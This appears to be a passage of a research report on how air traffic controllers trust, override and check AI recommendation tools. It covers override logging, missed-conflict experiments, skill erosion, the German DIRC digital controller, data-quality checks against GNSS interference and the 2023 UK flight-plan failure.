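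Learned systems may change more often and less visibly. The TAPAS flow model worked well on a new day's traffic only after further training, so the model that gave good results on Monday would be slightly different on Tuesday. Controllers who had carefully learned when to trust the model might have to relearn this after it was retrained. A new display can cause a similar problem even if the calculations stay the same. EUROCONTROL's *iNM Wave 2.3 Release Notes* (2026) gives 22 April 2026 as the planned date for a new flow management interface, part of a programme to replace the organisation's older systems.

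UK controllers must train and validate on a particular sector before they may control it, however good they are elsewhere. The same caution should apply to software used in new airspace. The TAPAS conflict prototype learned from traffic around Barcelona but advised on sectors around Madrid in the trial, so a good record at Barcelona would have been only weak evidence that its advice for Madrid was reliable.

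In all three situations a controller needs some way of checking the advice at the time, such as the predicted separation between the aircraft.

### What happens after a failure

Valle and colleagues warn that trust in a learned system develops slowly, can disappear quickly after a bad failure and is then hard to rebuild. This is plausible, but it rests on what participants said and on the researchers' judgement. Three-day simulations are too short to observe such a cycle.

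The other studies describe less sudden losses of trust. The controller watching Hawk and Falcon grew more negative with each repeated fault. The UK controller whose tool had caught them off guard became wary of it in certain situations and kept using it in the rest. How much trust controllers lose probably depends largely on whether they can tell what went wrong. If they know that a tool fails when an aircraft is climbing, they can stop trusting it for climbs, but if nobody can explain the failure, they have reason to doubt everything it recommends.

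Explanations may therefore be more useful after a failure than during normal work. NATS traced its 2023 failure to a specific fault and installed a fix within 21 days, which gave users a better basis for trust than a promise that the system was usually reliable.

CASA seems to have kept its users' trust after the 2018 outage, since the Spanish staff still trusted it in trials that Valle and colleagues reported four years later. The staff weren't asked about the outage, so this is only weak evidence. The outage was also fairly easy to forgive, because everyone could see that the system had stopped. But a bad recommendation looks much like a good one, so a controller who discovers they have followed one may wonder how many others they missed.

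### Training and a part in the design

Training lets controllers find an AI agent's weak spots before they use it with real aircraft. Procter and Rouncefield recommend teaching controllers the agent's methods, strengths and limits. The exercises should therefore include cases the agent handles badly.

Controllers also need to keep up their own skills, because they use them to judge the software. The controllers who noticed that Hawk was too cautious knew from experience how little a 12-knot difference mattered. IFATCA (2025), the international controllers' federation, argues that this kind of knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Its provisional policy is to oppose licences that would let controllers provide a service based solely on automation.

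In the UK, controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation. If recommendation software becomes common, regulators will have to decide whether an hour spent approving the turns it recommends should count in full toward that minimum. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on controlling.

Helping to design a tool can give controllers another reason to trust it, particularly if they can change it. Veyrié and colleagues used workshops with expert controllers to set limits on what the CODA assistant may take over, when it may do so and how far ahead it should show its planned actions. Consultation can still miss problems. The TAPAS developers refined their requirements with operational experts over several workshops, but traffic managers in the trial found that they couldn't accept only part of a proposal.

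Usually only a few controllers can help develop a change before it is introduced. NATS's *The role of air traffic control in future airspace* (2026) describes how the company involves controllers in redesigning airspace, which is a useful comparison, though it differs from introducing an AI tool. Some controllers help with the design, procedures, safety work and simulations, while the wider team begins formal training close to deployment, once the design is mature. Most controllers therefore have to trust the judgement of the colleagues who were involved.

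It is harder for controllers to trust a tool if their representatives say they were left out of its development. The US controllers' union distanced itself from SMART and said it had not been involved, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). But controllers who helped design a tool may be slower to see its faults, so providers would do well to have some controllers who had no part in the design test it before their colleagues rely on it.

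## How do controllers override a recommendation, and do they catch bad ones?

A controller who doubts a recommendation has to respond while the aircraft keep moving. Suppose the software proposes turning the northbound aircraft in the crossing example 15 degrees left. The controller can depart from that advice in five ways, some of which would not show up clearly in a log of button presses.

| Form of override | What the controller might do | What a log of button presses would show |
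|---|---|---|
| Reject | Decline the turn and look for another solution | A rejection |
| Adjust | Turn the aircraft 20 degrees left | Often an acceptance |
| Replace | Climb the eastbound aircraft 1,000 feet | A rejection, or no response |
| Ignore | Leave the recommendation unanswered | No response |
| Switch off | Close the tool, or take the aircraft back from it | Nothing about this recommendation |

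Not every tool offers all five. Controllers in the Italian MAHALO trial, for example, could alter the advice but not refuse it.

Ignoring a recommendation leaves the conflict unsolved at levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 it lets the turn go ahead.

### How the interface affects the choice

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes an older experiment in which the interface probably pushed people towards accepting the software's advice. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated traffic. The software occasionally proposed a way to solve a conflict or send an aircraft to its exit point. The researchers had scripted these proposals in advance instead of having an algorithm generate them. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and if they did neither, the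 software carried it out.

Participants who accepted a conflict solution still had to give at least one more instruction, to put the aircraft back on course. Those who rejected it had to give at least two, because they also had to solve the conflict themselves. The accept button was slightly more convenient to use because it sat above the reject button.

Participants could control an aircraft by hand only after the software had given advice about it, and they could then take control by pressing either button. Ten of the sixteen used the buttons mainly to do this and work around the software, so many of their "acceptances" were the first step of an override.

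Rejecting a recommendation inevitably creates some extra work, since somebody still has to solve the conflict. Designers can reduce this work by keeping an alternative solution close at hand, and they can avoid adding to it. Controllers are sensitive to even small amounts of extra work. Diedrich's student thesis on how automated systems should hand aircraft back, *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (2026), summarises an earlier study of a German digital controller. Participants in that study thought even two clicks were too many for passing an aircraft to the software or taking it back.

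Delay also makes a conflict harder to solve, because the turn needed to keep two aircraft apart grows as they get closer. A controller who spends two minutes deciding to reject the software's solution then needs a larger turn and has less time to work it out. This favours accepting the recommendation, particularly when the controller doubts it but has no alternative ready.

Traffic managers have more time, but in the TAPAS flow trial they had to accept or reject each bundle of measures as a whole. If nine measures in a bundle of ten are sound, a manager who objects to the tenth must either accept it or give up the other nine. Letting managers remove one measure would help only if the software then recalculated the rest.

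### What to record, and who answers for the outcome

A log has to follow the aircraft as well as the buttons. If a controller accepts a 15-degree turn and changes it to 25 degrees ten seconds later, the second instruction is the better guide to what they thought of the first. A log that could support a safety review would contain at least:

- the recommendation, the separation it predicted, and the traffic data and software version behind it
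- what the screen showed, and when it appeared
- the controller's response and its timing
- every later instruction to either aircraft in the conflict
- the separation the aircraft actually reached
- who had control of each aircraft at each moment, the person or the software

The log will still not contain the controller's reasons. Asking for them during a conflict would distract from the traffic, so reviewers would do better to replay a sample of cases with the controller after the shift.

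Responsibility is fairly clear at levels 1 and 2. The controller keeps full authority and is therefore responsible for the instruction, even if the software suggested it. The provider is responsible for deploying the tool and for its design, including the order of the buttons and what happens if the controller doesn't press one.

Level 3 makes this harder. Diedrich cites principles by Charles Billings, under which people must keep responsibility and ultimate control. They can do so only if they are involved and informed, and if the automation is predictable enough for them to monitor. A controller who had ten seconds to veto a turn while talking to another pilot hardly meets those conditions. It would be unreasonable to treat that controller's silence as considered approval, although a log might record it that way.

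The problem is even greater in the most automated mode planned for ARGOS, EUROCONTROL's prototype at Maastricht. In that mode, the software would control aircraft without a controller's supervision, so nobody in the operations room would approve individual instructions. The organisation that decided when the software may run alone would have to answer for them.

### The same acceptance rate, with very different results

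Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are sound and 50 are flawed. Two controllers respond as follows.

| | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 900 of 950 | 860 of 950 |
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 91% | 91% |
| Flawed recommendations caught | 80% | 0% |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 5.3% | 9.5% |

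The second controller does worse on both counts. The acceptance rate doesn't show this because sound recommendations outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, so the rate mostly reflects how the controller responds to sound ones.

A review of only the overrides can miss the tool's mistakes. Each controller rejected 90 recommendations. The first controller's 90 include 40 flawed ones, which could teach the developers a lot. The second controller's 90 include none, so a reviewer who saw only those would conclude that the tool never makes mistakes and that the controller is too fussy.

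Reviewers therefore need to check accepted recommendations too. A random sample of 100 from the first controller would contain about one flawed recommendation, and a sample of 100 from the second would contain five or six. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were flawed, a sample that size would usually contain none. The provider would then need to check thousands or plant known errors in a simulator.

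As in the 2015 Swedish experiments, acceptance did not always mean agreement. Valle and colleagues report that controllers in the TAPAS conflict trial tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, as long as those solved the conflict. This may be sensible, because a safe turn that isn't the controller's first choice can be better than working on the problem for another half-minute.

### Wrong advice that looks right

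Borst and colleagues tested whether people could spot wrong advice. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind where the radar showed it. The software used the broadcast position to draw its solution space diagram, which shows safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The red area for that aircraft was therefore in the wrong place, and some headings and speeds that looked safe would have led to a loss of separation. As a result, three of the four recommendations in each faulty run were wrong.

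A predicted separation would not have exposed this error, because it would have been calculated from the same bad position. Participants had to notice that the red area didn't match the aircraft on the radar. To help with this, half of them could click on a red area to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its red area.

In the more complex traffic, significantly more people with the highlighting tool identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with it (p = .046), but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Participants in both groups often accepted the wrong advice, and only three of the sixteen rejected nearly all of it. Two of those three had the highlighting tool and used it most efficiently, by starting from the red areas.

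Participants sometimes accepted advice even after noticing a fault, for at least two reasons. Some accepted it in order to take over the aircraft, as described above. Others misread the fault. They thought the display was making the red area too wide or too narrow, so that the advice was merely inefficient, and they accepted it and then trimmed the turn. They had to make more corrections later because they had not found the real fault.

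The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that a more transparent display helps people find out what is wrong, but much less to the idea that they will then make the right choice to accept or reject the recommendation. With eight people in each group and a simulator running at three times normal speed, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in rejections. Borst and colleagues conclude that accept and reject counts are a poor measure of whether people detected the fault.

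Research on other kinds of automation is more encouraging. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency made people working with automation much more accurate and moderately faster. The analysis covered automation failures as well as normal operation. It also found that transparency made people depend on the automation more, which helps only when the automation is right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people use automation more accurately in experiments with uninhabited vehicles, but it found no benefit from telling them how confident the automation was. The tasks in those experiments resemble a traffic manager's choice between plans more than a controller's next instruction, so the results may not apply to a live conflict.

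A recommendation can also stop people from making a check they would otherwise have made. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested this with pilots choosing an airport. In one scenario, the pilots should have avoided Hanover because of heavy traffic, which the support system did not take into account. Pilots who received a recommendation were six times as likely to choose Hanover without considering the traffic as pilots without AI support. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large. The same could plausibly happen to controllers, because someone judging a proposal may look only at the factors it mentions and miss others they would have considered when finding a solution themselves.

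### Conflicts the software missed

Software can also fail by leaving out something the controller needs to know. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues studied this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), using a simplified simulation with 204 Australian university students. Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour runs. The automation handled 24 of them correctly, and the student had to find the other six.

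Half the students had automation that highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, but they still had to work out which pairs were in conflict and intervene. The other half had automation that resolved conflicts itself by having one of the aircraft climb 1,000 feet. When the automation missed a conflict, the first version didn't highlight the pair and the second took no action.

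The two groups caught similar proportions of the missed conflicts, but students whose automation normally solved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the highlighting group to deal with the ones it missed. In that time, two jets meeting head-on at 480 knots each close by about 3.2 nautical miles. The highlighting group reacted faster but had more false alarms, in which students intervened between aircraft that would have passed safely.

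The students also rated their workload and fatigue every three minutes on a ten-point scale. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.40. This suggests that controllers may be less likely to catch the software's errors when they are busy, which is also when they most want its help.

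Students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust had risen above their own average, contrary to what a simple account of complacency would predict. In the team's 2022 experiment, rising trust had been followed by slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen in the later experiment because students had learned to predict the automation's errors. That would fit what UK controllers say about learning where a tool goes wrong, but nobody has yet explained why the two experiments' results differ.

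These students were beginners, and their automation missed one conflict in five. Professional controllers would know much better what to look for. But a tool that providers were willing to buy would fail much less often, and rarer failures may be harder to notice.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people give a tool the benefit of the doubt if it starts out reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment with 60 people in which a decision aid sometimes became 5 or 10 percentage points less reliable without warning. Over the longer observation periods, it took a bigger drop to make people report a problem if the aid had started out 90% reliable than if it had started at 75%. Yet a drop from 90% should be easier to notice, because five extra errors per 100 stand out more from random variation when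 the usual number is ten than when it is 25.

A missed conflict is even harder to find if the software marks it as solved. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026), 20 professional controllers in Toulouse handled 24 minutes of dense simulated traffic, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. They worked for eight minutes with a full set of automated tools, eight with ordinary tools, and eight after the automated tools returned with faults. In that last phase, the conflict solver flagged aircraft as being managed but left the conflict unsolved.

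This is probably the most realistic failure in any of these experiments, and the participants were controllers. Unfortunately, the study was about brain activity. Its performance score combined an expert's rating, the controller's own rating and how fast the controller answered a pop-up question. The score therefore does not show what share of the false flags controllers noticed. The faulty phase also always came last, when the controllers may have been tired.

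The effect of late advice is harder to judge from existing trials, because the late advice in the Swedish MAHALO trial also differed in other ways.

### Why the Spanish controllers caught every failure

The TAPAS conflict trial seems more reassuring at first. Valle and colleagues made the learned prototype malfunction while it was at level 3. In every such run, the controller noticed the malfunction, took over and solved the remaining conflicts.

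The researchers had expected this, because the participants were well-trained controllers. They had spent their careers solving conflicts by hand and had worked with the prototype for at most three days, so their skills were fresh and they had little experience of the software being right. They also knew they were testing a prototype, which must have kept them alert.

The result shows that a practised controller can recover from a malfunction of this system in one or two familiar sectors, but not how well the same person would do after five years of supervising it. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs, how long detection took or exactly what the malfunctions were. The type of malfunction matters because a system that stops issuing instructions is much easier to catch than one that issues a turn 3 degrees too small.

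### Does monitoring erode the skill to take over?

The controllers in that trial themselves argued that someone who only monitors traffic will gradually lose the ability to control it. They said that because the software will work well most of the time, controllers will get little practice and will no longer be able to recover safely when it fails in a complex situation. They accepted levels 1 and 2 as workable but were divided about level 3.

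Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since people get worse at things they stop doing. The open questions are how fast the skill fades and how much practice would preserve it.

Much of the evidence concerns pilots. Diedrich summarises an analysis of airline crews which found that automation had shifted pilots from flying the aircraft to monitoring it, reducing their situational awareness and weakening their manual skills. These effects can make it harder to regain control after a failure. Diedrich assumes that controllers would be affected in the same way. That is reasonable, but controllers rely more on planning and judgement than on manual skills, and the two may fade at different rates.

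The students in the Australian experiment had a 12-second delay because they had been following the traffic less closely, not because they had lost skill. They had learned the task the same day and used the automation for 90 minutes, so they had little skill to lose. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found this pattern more widely. As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of what is happening and worse at taking over.

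The right remedy depends on whether a controller has lost track of the traffic or lost the skill. Controllers who have lost track need a display that brings them up to date, or a reason to keep following the traffic. A display can't restore lost skill, which takes months of practice.

The obvious remedy for lost skill is to keep controllers solving conflicts, either by leaving the decision to them or by giving them regular shifts without the software. Both give up some of the efficiency the software was supposed to bring. Valle and colleagues add that controllers would need thorough training in regaining control, and that the software should have a degraded mode in which it warns them that it is malfunctioning. Such a warning would help with faults the software can detect, but not with the false position in the Delft experiment, because the software there treated the bad data as valid.

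To counter lost attention, researchers have proposed automation that adapts to the controller's state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019) described a system that would hand tasks back to the controller when their vigilance fell. It would also use an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft the controller had not looked at in the time the aircraft takes to fly 1.5 miles, or about 11 seconds at 480 knots.

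Giving the controller more work could work for someone who is bored in quiet traffic. It is less convincing for a tired controller, who would be least able to do the extra work. If the trigger is workload instead, the natural response to an overloaded controller is to let the software do more, but the Australian results suggest that the controller will then be slower to step in if the software misses something. Griffiths and colleagues failed to reproduce several of their own earlier findings about which states predict a good takeover, so it seems too early to build a system that depends on those findings.

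### The German digital controller and 25% more traffic

In its four-year LOKI project, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) went beyond recommendations and developed the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), which takes over some tasks and works beside a human controller. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) describes DIRC as AI-based but does not explain which parts are learned. In simulations, the human controller and DIRC together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector.

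*Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) reports that delays caused by air traffic control constraints, especially staff shortages, cost airlines in Europe about €1.9 billion a year, and that employing the controllers costs about €2.9 billion. Two controllers normally share a sector, one giving instructions and the other planning. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents DIRC as a way to run a sector with one. It reports that European controllers took part in the exercises and that the traffic was handled safely and efficiently.

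Diedrich explains that the controller can cancel a delegation to DIRC at any time and take the aircraft back at once. DIRC can also return an aircraft automatically when the system reaches its limits, and users insisted that it always give a reason. They wanted it to do this in an emergency or when it had failed to solve a conflict.

Diedrich compared several versions of this handover in a workshop with experts. One recommendation is that if two aircraft are in conflict, DIRC should return both together, so that the controller can move either. Another is that a countdown should show when the handover will begin. The experts saw no advantage in splitting control of one aircraft between DIRC and the controller, for example by letting DIRC keep control of headings after its software for levels had failed.

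These rules suit one or two aircraft at a time. A failure that returns all of them to the controller at once is harder to handle, and Diedrich identifies it as a particular source of workload. DIRC sends its instructions as text messages over a data link, so it can control only aircraft with a working link. If the link failed across the whole sector, the controller would have to take over every aircraft under DIRC's control at the same time.

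Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour and each flight spends 15 minutes in it. At full capacity it contains 10 aircraft on average. With 25% more traffic, 50 flights enter each hour and the average rises to 12 or 13. If DIRC is handling half of them and the human suddenly has to take over, the human's load doubles from about six aircraft to about 12. That exceeds the sector's declared capacity, which was set for two people.

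Traffic also keeps arriving. At 50 flights an hour, a new aircraft enters every 72 seconds. If neighbouring sectors take ten minutes to start holding or diverting traffic, eight more will have entered by then. About as many will have left, so the sector stays overloaded for those ten minutes and then takes up to another quarter of an hour to clear. Delaying flights on the ground would help only later, because the aircraft about to enter the sector are already in the air.

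A provider could make this safer in several ways, but each gives up part of the benefit. It could keep a second controller on standby, which would save fewer staff positions. It could limit traffic to what one person can handle alone, which would remove the extra capacity. Or it could require DIRC to space aircraft so that they would stay separated for some time without further instructions, which would probably reduce the number that fit in the airspace.

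ARGOS takes the third approach. EUROCONTROL says ARGOS's solutions keep the traffic safe for a certain period if something unexpected happens, such as an aircraft losing its data link or failing to carry out an instruction within two minutes. The controller can use that period to regain awareness of the traffic. But ARGOS is meant to work alone only in quiet traffic, such as at night, when there are few aircraft to hand back and they are far apart. DLR's 25% figure comes from heavy traffic, and its announcement gives no results for a run in which DIRC failed at that load.

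## What must be checked in the live data?

In the Delft experiment, the software calculated its advice correctly from a position that was wrong by 7.5 miles, and participants often accepted the advice. A controller who is resolving a conflict has little time to check the data, so the software has to look for such faults before it recommends anything.

### What goes in and how it goes wrong

A conflict tool mainly needs aircraft positions and flight plans. A flow tool also needs the weather, each sector's capacity, the runways in use and the number of controllers on duty. Any of this data can arrive late, be missing or be wrong.

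| Input | Example of a fault | What the software may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance positions | A report arrives late, or interference falsifies it | Propose a turn that leaves too little room |
| Flight plans | An airline refiles a plan, and both versions stay in the system | Count one flight twice and find a hotspot that isn't there |
| Weather | The forecast is three hours old and the storm has moved | Route flights around clear air and into the storm |
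| Sector capacity | Nobody has lowered the figure after an equipment failure | Miss a real hotspot |
| Runway use | An airport has changed its landing direction, but one data feed still gives the old one | Predict arrivals along the wrong path |
| Staffing | The plan assumes a split sector, but a controller is ill | Allow more flights than one team can handle |

A missing value is easy to notice, but most other faults leave a value that looks normal, such as a capacity of 40 that was right yesterday but is wrong today.

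Sources can also contradict each other. The FAA says that airlines and its own staff often plan from different data and timelines, so they find some problems only when flights are at the gate or already in the air. The FAA's SMART software is meant to give them the same information, which should remove many contradictions. But if a shared figure is wrong, everyone will plan from it and have no second figure to check it against.

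A learned system can err even when its data is accurate. If a border closure pushes long-haul flights through a sector that rarely had any, every position and flight plan may be correct, but the model was never trained on traffic like this.

### Half a minute and five departure times

The TAPAS conflict prototype received new radar tracks and flight plans every 30 seconds, according to Valle and colleagues. An aircraft at 480 knots flies 4 nautical miles in that time, so if software treats a 30-second-old position as current, the position is wrong by most of the 5-mile separation minimum.

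The effect of old data depends on which aircraft's position is old. In the crossing example, the software calculates that a 15-degree left turn by the northbound aircraft will leave 7.4 miles between the two aircraft, and the screen would show that distance whichever position was old. If both positions are 30 seconds old, the turn actually leaves 6.6 miles. If only the eastbound aircraft's position is old, it leaves 9.8 miles. If only the northbound aircraft's position is old, it leaves 4.2 miles, which is a loss of separation.

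Flow software can also go wrong without any obvious sign. Suppose a sector becomes a hotspot when more than 44 flights are due in an hour. The software counts 46 and recommends delaying two. However, five of the 46 have wrong departure times and will reach the sector after the hour has ended. The true count is 41, so there is no hotspot and the delays are needless. The five late flights will also add to the traffic in a later hour, but the software hasn't counted them there.

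Five errors in the other direction would make a true count of 46 look like 41. The software would then recommend nothing, so the traffic manager would have no proposal to question.

### Checking each report

The first and simplest check is whether a message has the right format and its values fall within possible limits. This would stop a heading of 400 degrees or a flight plan with no destination. It would not catch either fault in the examples above, because the old position and the wrong departure times are ordinary values.

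Time stamps would let the software detect the old position. If a position is 30 seconds old, the software can advance it 4 miles along the aircraft's track before calculating anything, and it can reject positions older than a set limit. The correction works only if the aircraft has kept its heading and speed. The stamp must give the time of measurement, because a position can already be old when the message arrives.

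Learned predictors can cope with some irregularity in the data. Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026), in *FlowATC*, trained one on 1.15 million stretches of flight over the San Francisco Bay Area, using position reports at their original, uneven intervals. It still worked when the researchers removed some reports and retrained it. This result is useful where coverage is always thin, but it doesn't show how a model trained on a full feed would perform if half the reports suddenly stopped.

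The software should next compare sources. An airport's own record of which aircraft have left their stands could reveal the five wrong departure times. In the Delft experiment, a comparison with radar would have revealed the 7.5-mile error immediately. But when two sources disagree, the software can establish only that at least one is wrong. A third source can help identify which one if it doesn't share the same fault, and satellite-navigation interference has made it harder to guarantee that it doesn't.

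### Positions corrupted by interference

Most airliners broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, which gets it from satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the position disappears or becomes less accurate. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, and the aircraft may then broadcast a false position with no sign that it is wrong.

Both have become common near conflict zones. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air navigation providers, cites an OPSGROUP count that rose from about 300 incidents a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August. Incidents in regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to airline industry figures reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, listed 43 main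 affected regions for the week to 25 November 2026. Warsaw, the destination of the example flight from Madrid, was thirteenth on the list.

EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future and sets 2026 as the date for minimum requirements for tools that monitor it.

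Aircraft send a quality code from 0 to 11 with each position, and EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad when it looks for jamming. Spoofing is harder to detect with this code, because a receiver that accepts counterfeit signals may report high confidence in the wrong position.

Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, tested a check for physically implausible speeds. They searched 607 million position reports from Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026 for aircraft that appeared to exceed 650 metres a second, or about 1,260 knots. They found 54,309 such reports during the five weeks when an official notice warned of unreliable GPS in South Korean airspace.

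Most of these reports turned out to give correct positions. Suppose an aircraft flies 8 miles in a minute, but a receiver's faulty clock records the two reports as 20 seconds apart. The aircraft appears to be flying at 1,440 knots, although both positions are correct. To rule out such cases, the researchers drew a smooth curve through the neighbouring reports and measured how far the suspect report lay from it. They also measured the suspect report's distance from the previous one. Only 3,065 reports were abnormal on both measures.

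More than 99% of those 3,065 reports carried good quality codes, so a tool that relied on the codes would have used nearly all of them. That figure may not hold for all interference, because the researchers looked for sudden jumps and not for the weaker signals typical of jamming. They also had no independent record of where the aircraft were. The timing does support their method, which found 250 clusters of affected aircraft while the notice was in force and none in the four weeks before.

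A false position shows up as a jump when it first appears. If it then moves at a normal speed, every later report looks plausible, and only a comparison with another source will reveal the error. CANSO says controllers can fall back on radar, on position reports by radio, or on multilateration, which locates an aircraft from the times its signal reaches several ground stations. But most multilateration systems, and some radars, also get their time from navigation satellites.

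In August 2024, every aircraft on the screen of one sector near a conflict zone jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two aircraft at the edge of the airspace disappeared. Engineers found that interference had affected the clocks of three of the five radars. Software that chose positions by majority vote could have used the wrong positions from those three radars. Developers therefore need to know which sources depend on the same clock and count them as one source when comparing positions.

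### When the data are right but unfamiliar

Once the individual reports have passed these checks, the software should compare the whole situation with its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which its developers have shown that it works. These conditions might include the number of aircraft, the wind, the sectors in use and the equipment that must be working. If developers have tested a tool with up to 15 aircraft in a sector and there are now 18, its advice might still be good, but they have no evidence that it is.

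Interference shows why the domain has to include what aircraft can do. Controllers in the region that CANSO describes filed 2,653 interference reports in 2024, and in 513 of them they had to give the crew headings because the aircraft could no longer navigate by itself. The TAPAS prototype can propose sending an aircraft direct to a waypoint, which a crew in that situation might be unable to fly. In another case, a false terrain warning made a crew climb from 37,000 feet without clearance while another aircraft was approaching at 38,000, and the two lost the required 1,000 feet of separation. Even with accurate positions, software that expected the first aircraft to stay level would have missed the conflict until the climb began.

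Limits on single values can't catch cases where each value is normal but the combination is new. A learned system therefore also needs a measure of how closely current traffic resembles its training data.

That resemblance usually weakens with time. The best evidence comes from software that predicts delays rather than recommends routes. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) describes a test of five very simple predictors on US flights from 2010 to 2025. Each used one fact, such as the airline or the day of the week, to predict how late a flight would arrive. The predictor that used departure hour was clearly the best in summer. When another predictor was best in a given month, it was best again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

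*Aeolus* (2025) gives an example of a sudden change. Its researchers trained models on flights from March to August 2020, the worst of the pandemic disruption, and tested them on September and October. Models trained only on July and August were 3.8 percentage points more accurate on average. The four extra months of data made the predictions worse, although part of the difference may be because July and August were closer in time to the test.

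A modern routing tool uses far more information than these predictors and may perform better as traffic changes. The TAPAS trials didn't test this, because the developers trained both prototypes on 2019 traffic and tried them on traffic from the same year. Even within that year, the flow system left many more hotspots on a day it had not trained on. Regulators can require good training data before approval, but traffic will keep changing afterwards.

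Developers can detect such changes by monitoring prediction error. The software stores each prediction and compares it with what happened. If its ten-minute forecasts are usually off by an average of 2 miles and this week they are off by 4, something has changed, even if nobody knows what. However, it takes ten minutes to find out that a ten-minute forecast was wrong, and some forecasts can't be checked because controllers act on them. If a controller turns an aircraft to prevent a predicted conflict, the conflict doesn't happen, but that doesn't mean the prediction was wrong. The monitor therefore has to rely mainly on flights that controllers left alone.

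De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait in software that predicts how cars will move. They split the track already observed into two halves and trained a separate component to predict the second half from the first. The warning score is the size of the adjustment that the component's last layer would need to reduce its error. On two driving datasets, this score detected unfamiliar conditions substantially better than earlier methods. The method may work less well for aircraft, which often fly straight for many minutes, so the recent track gives little hint of coming changes.

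### The flight plan that stopped the UK system

A check is useful only if it leads to the right response. The UK flight-plan system that failed on 28 August 2023 had correctly identified an impossible route before it shut itself down. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

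EUROCONTROL's system had converted the plan to a standard format and added waypoints. The UK software then had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, but it rejected the first two candidates for the exit because EUROCONTROL had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan included DVL, but there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

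The software detected that this made no sense, but it could not set one plan aside, so it stopped processing all of them. The backup system ran the same software and received the same plan, and both systems were down within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period.

The plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and stopped. According to NATS, the log showed a problem but not which plan had caused it. Engineers did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The panel found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

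The CAA's panel concluded that the system should have dealt with the plan better, for example by quarantining it. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest choice. The manufacturer also worried that if the system lost one message, later amendments to the same plan might be corrupted. These are good reasons not to delete a suspect plan, but weaker reasons not to hold it for a person to examine. The software could also have been designed to stop completely only if several plans failed in a row.

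This was conventional software, so its failure is weak evidence about learned systems. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reports that Richard Everson, a professor of machine learning at Exeter, declined to comment on whether AI could have avoided the failure. The case does show that software needs a way to isolate an item it can't process, identify it and keep working on the rest. A backup running the same software gives no protection against data that the software can't handle.

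### What the tool should do, and what the controller should see

When a check fails, a recommendation tool can withhold its advice, give it with a warning, or fall back to a simpler function. The right choice depends on how much the fault could change the advice.

| What the check finds | What the tool should do | What the user should see |
|---|---|---|
| The northbound aircraft's position is 30 seconds old | Correct the position and allow a wider margin | The age of the position, beside the aircraft |
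| Radar and broadcast positions differ by 7.5 miles | Withhold advice for that aircraft and any it could meet | Both positions, and a note that they disagree |
| Five departure times in a count of 46 are unconfirmed | Warn, and hold back the delays until someone checks | "46 flights, 5 unconfirmed, threshold 44" |
| Traffic is outside the operational design domain | Fall back to marking conflicts without proposing solutions | One clear message that solutions are off, and why |
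| Forecast errors have doubled this week | Alert the supervisor and engineers, and shorten the forecast if necessary | A notice at the start of the shift |

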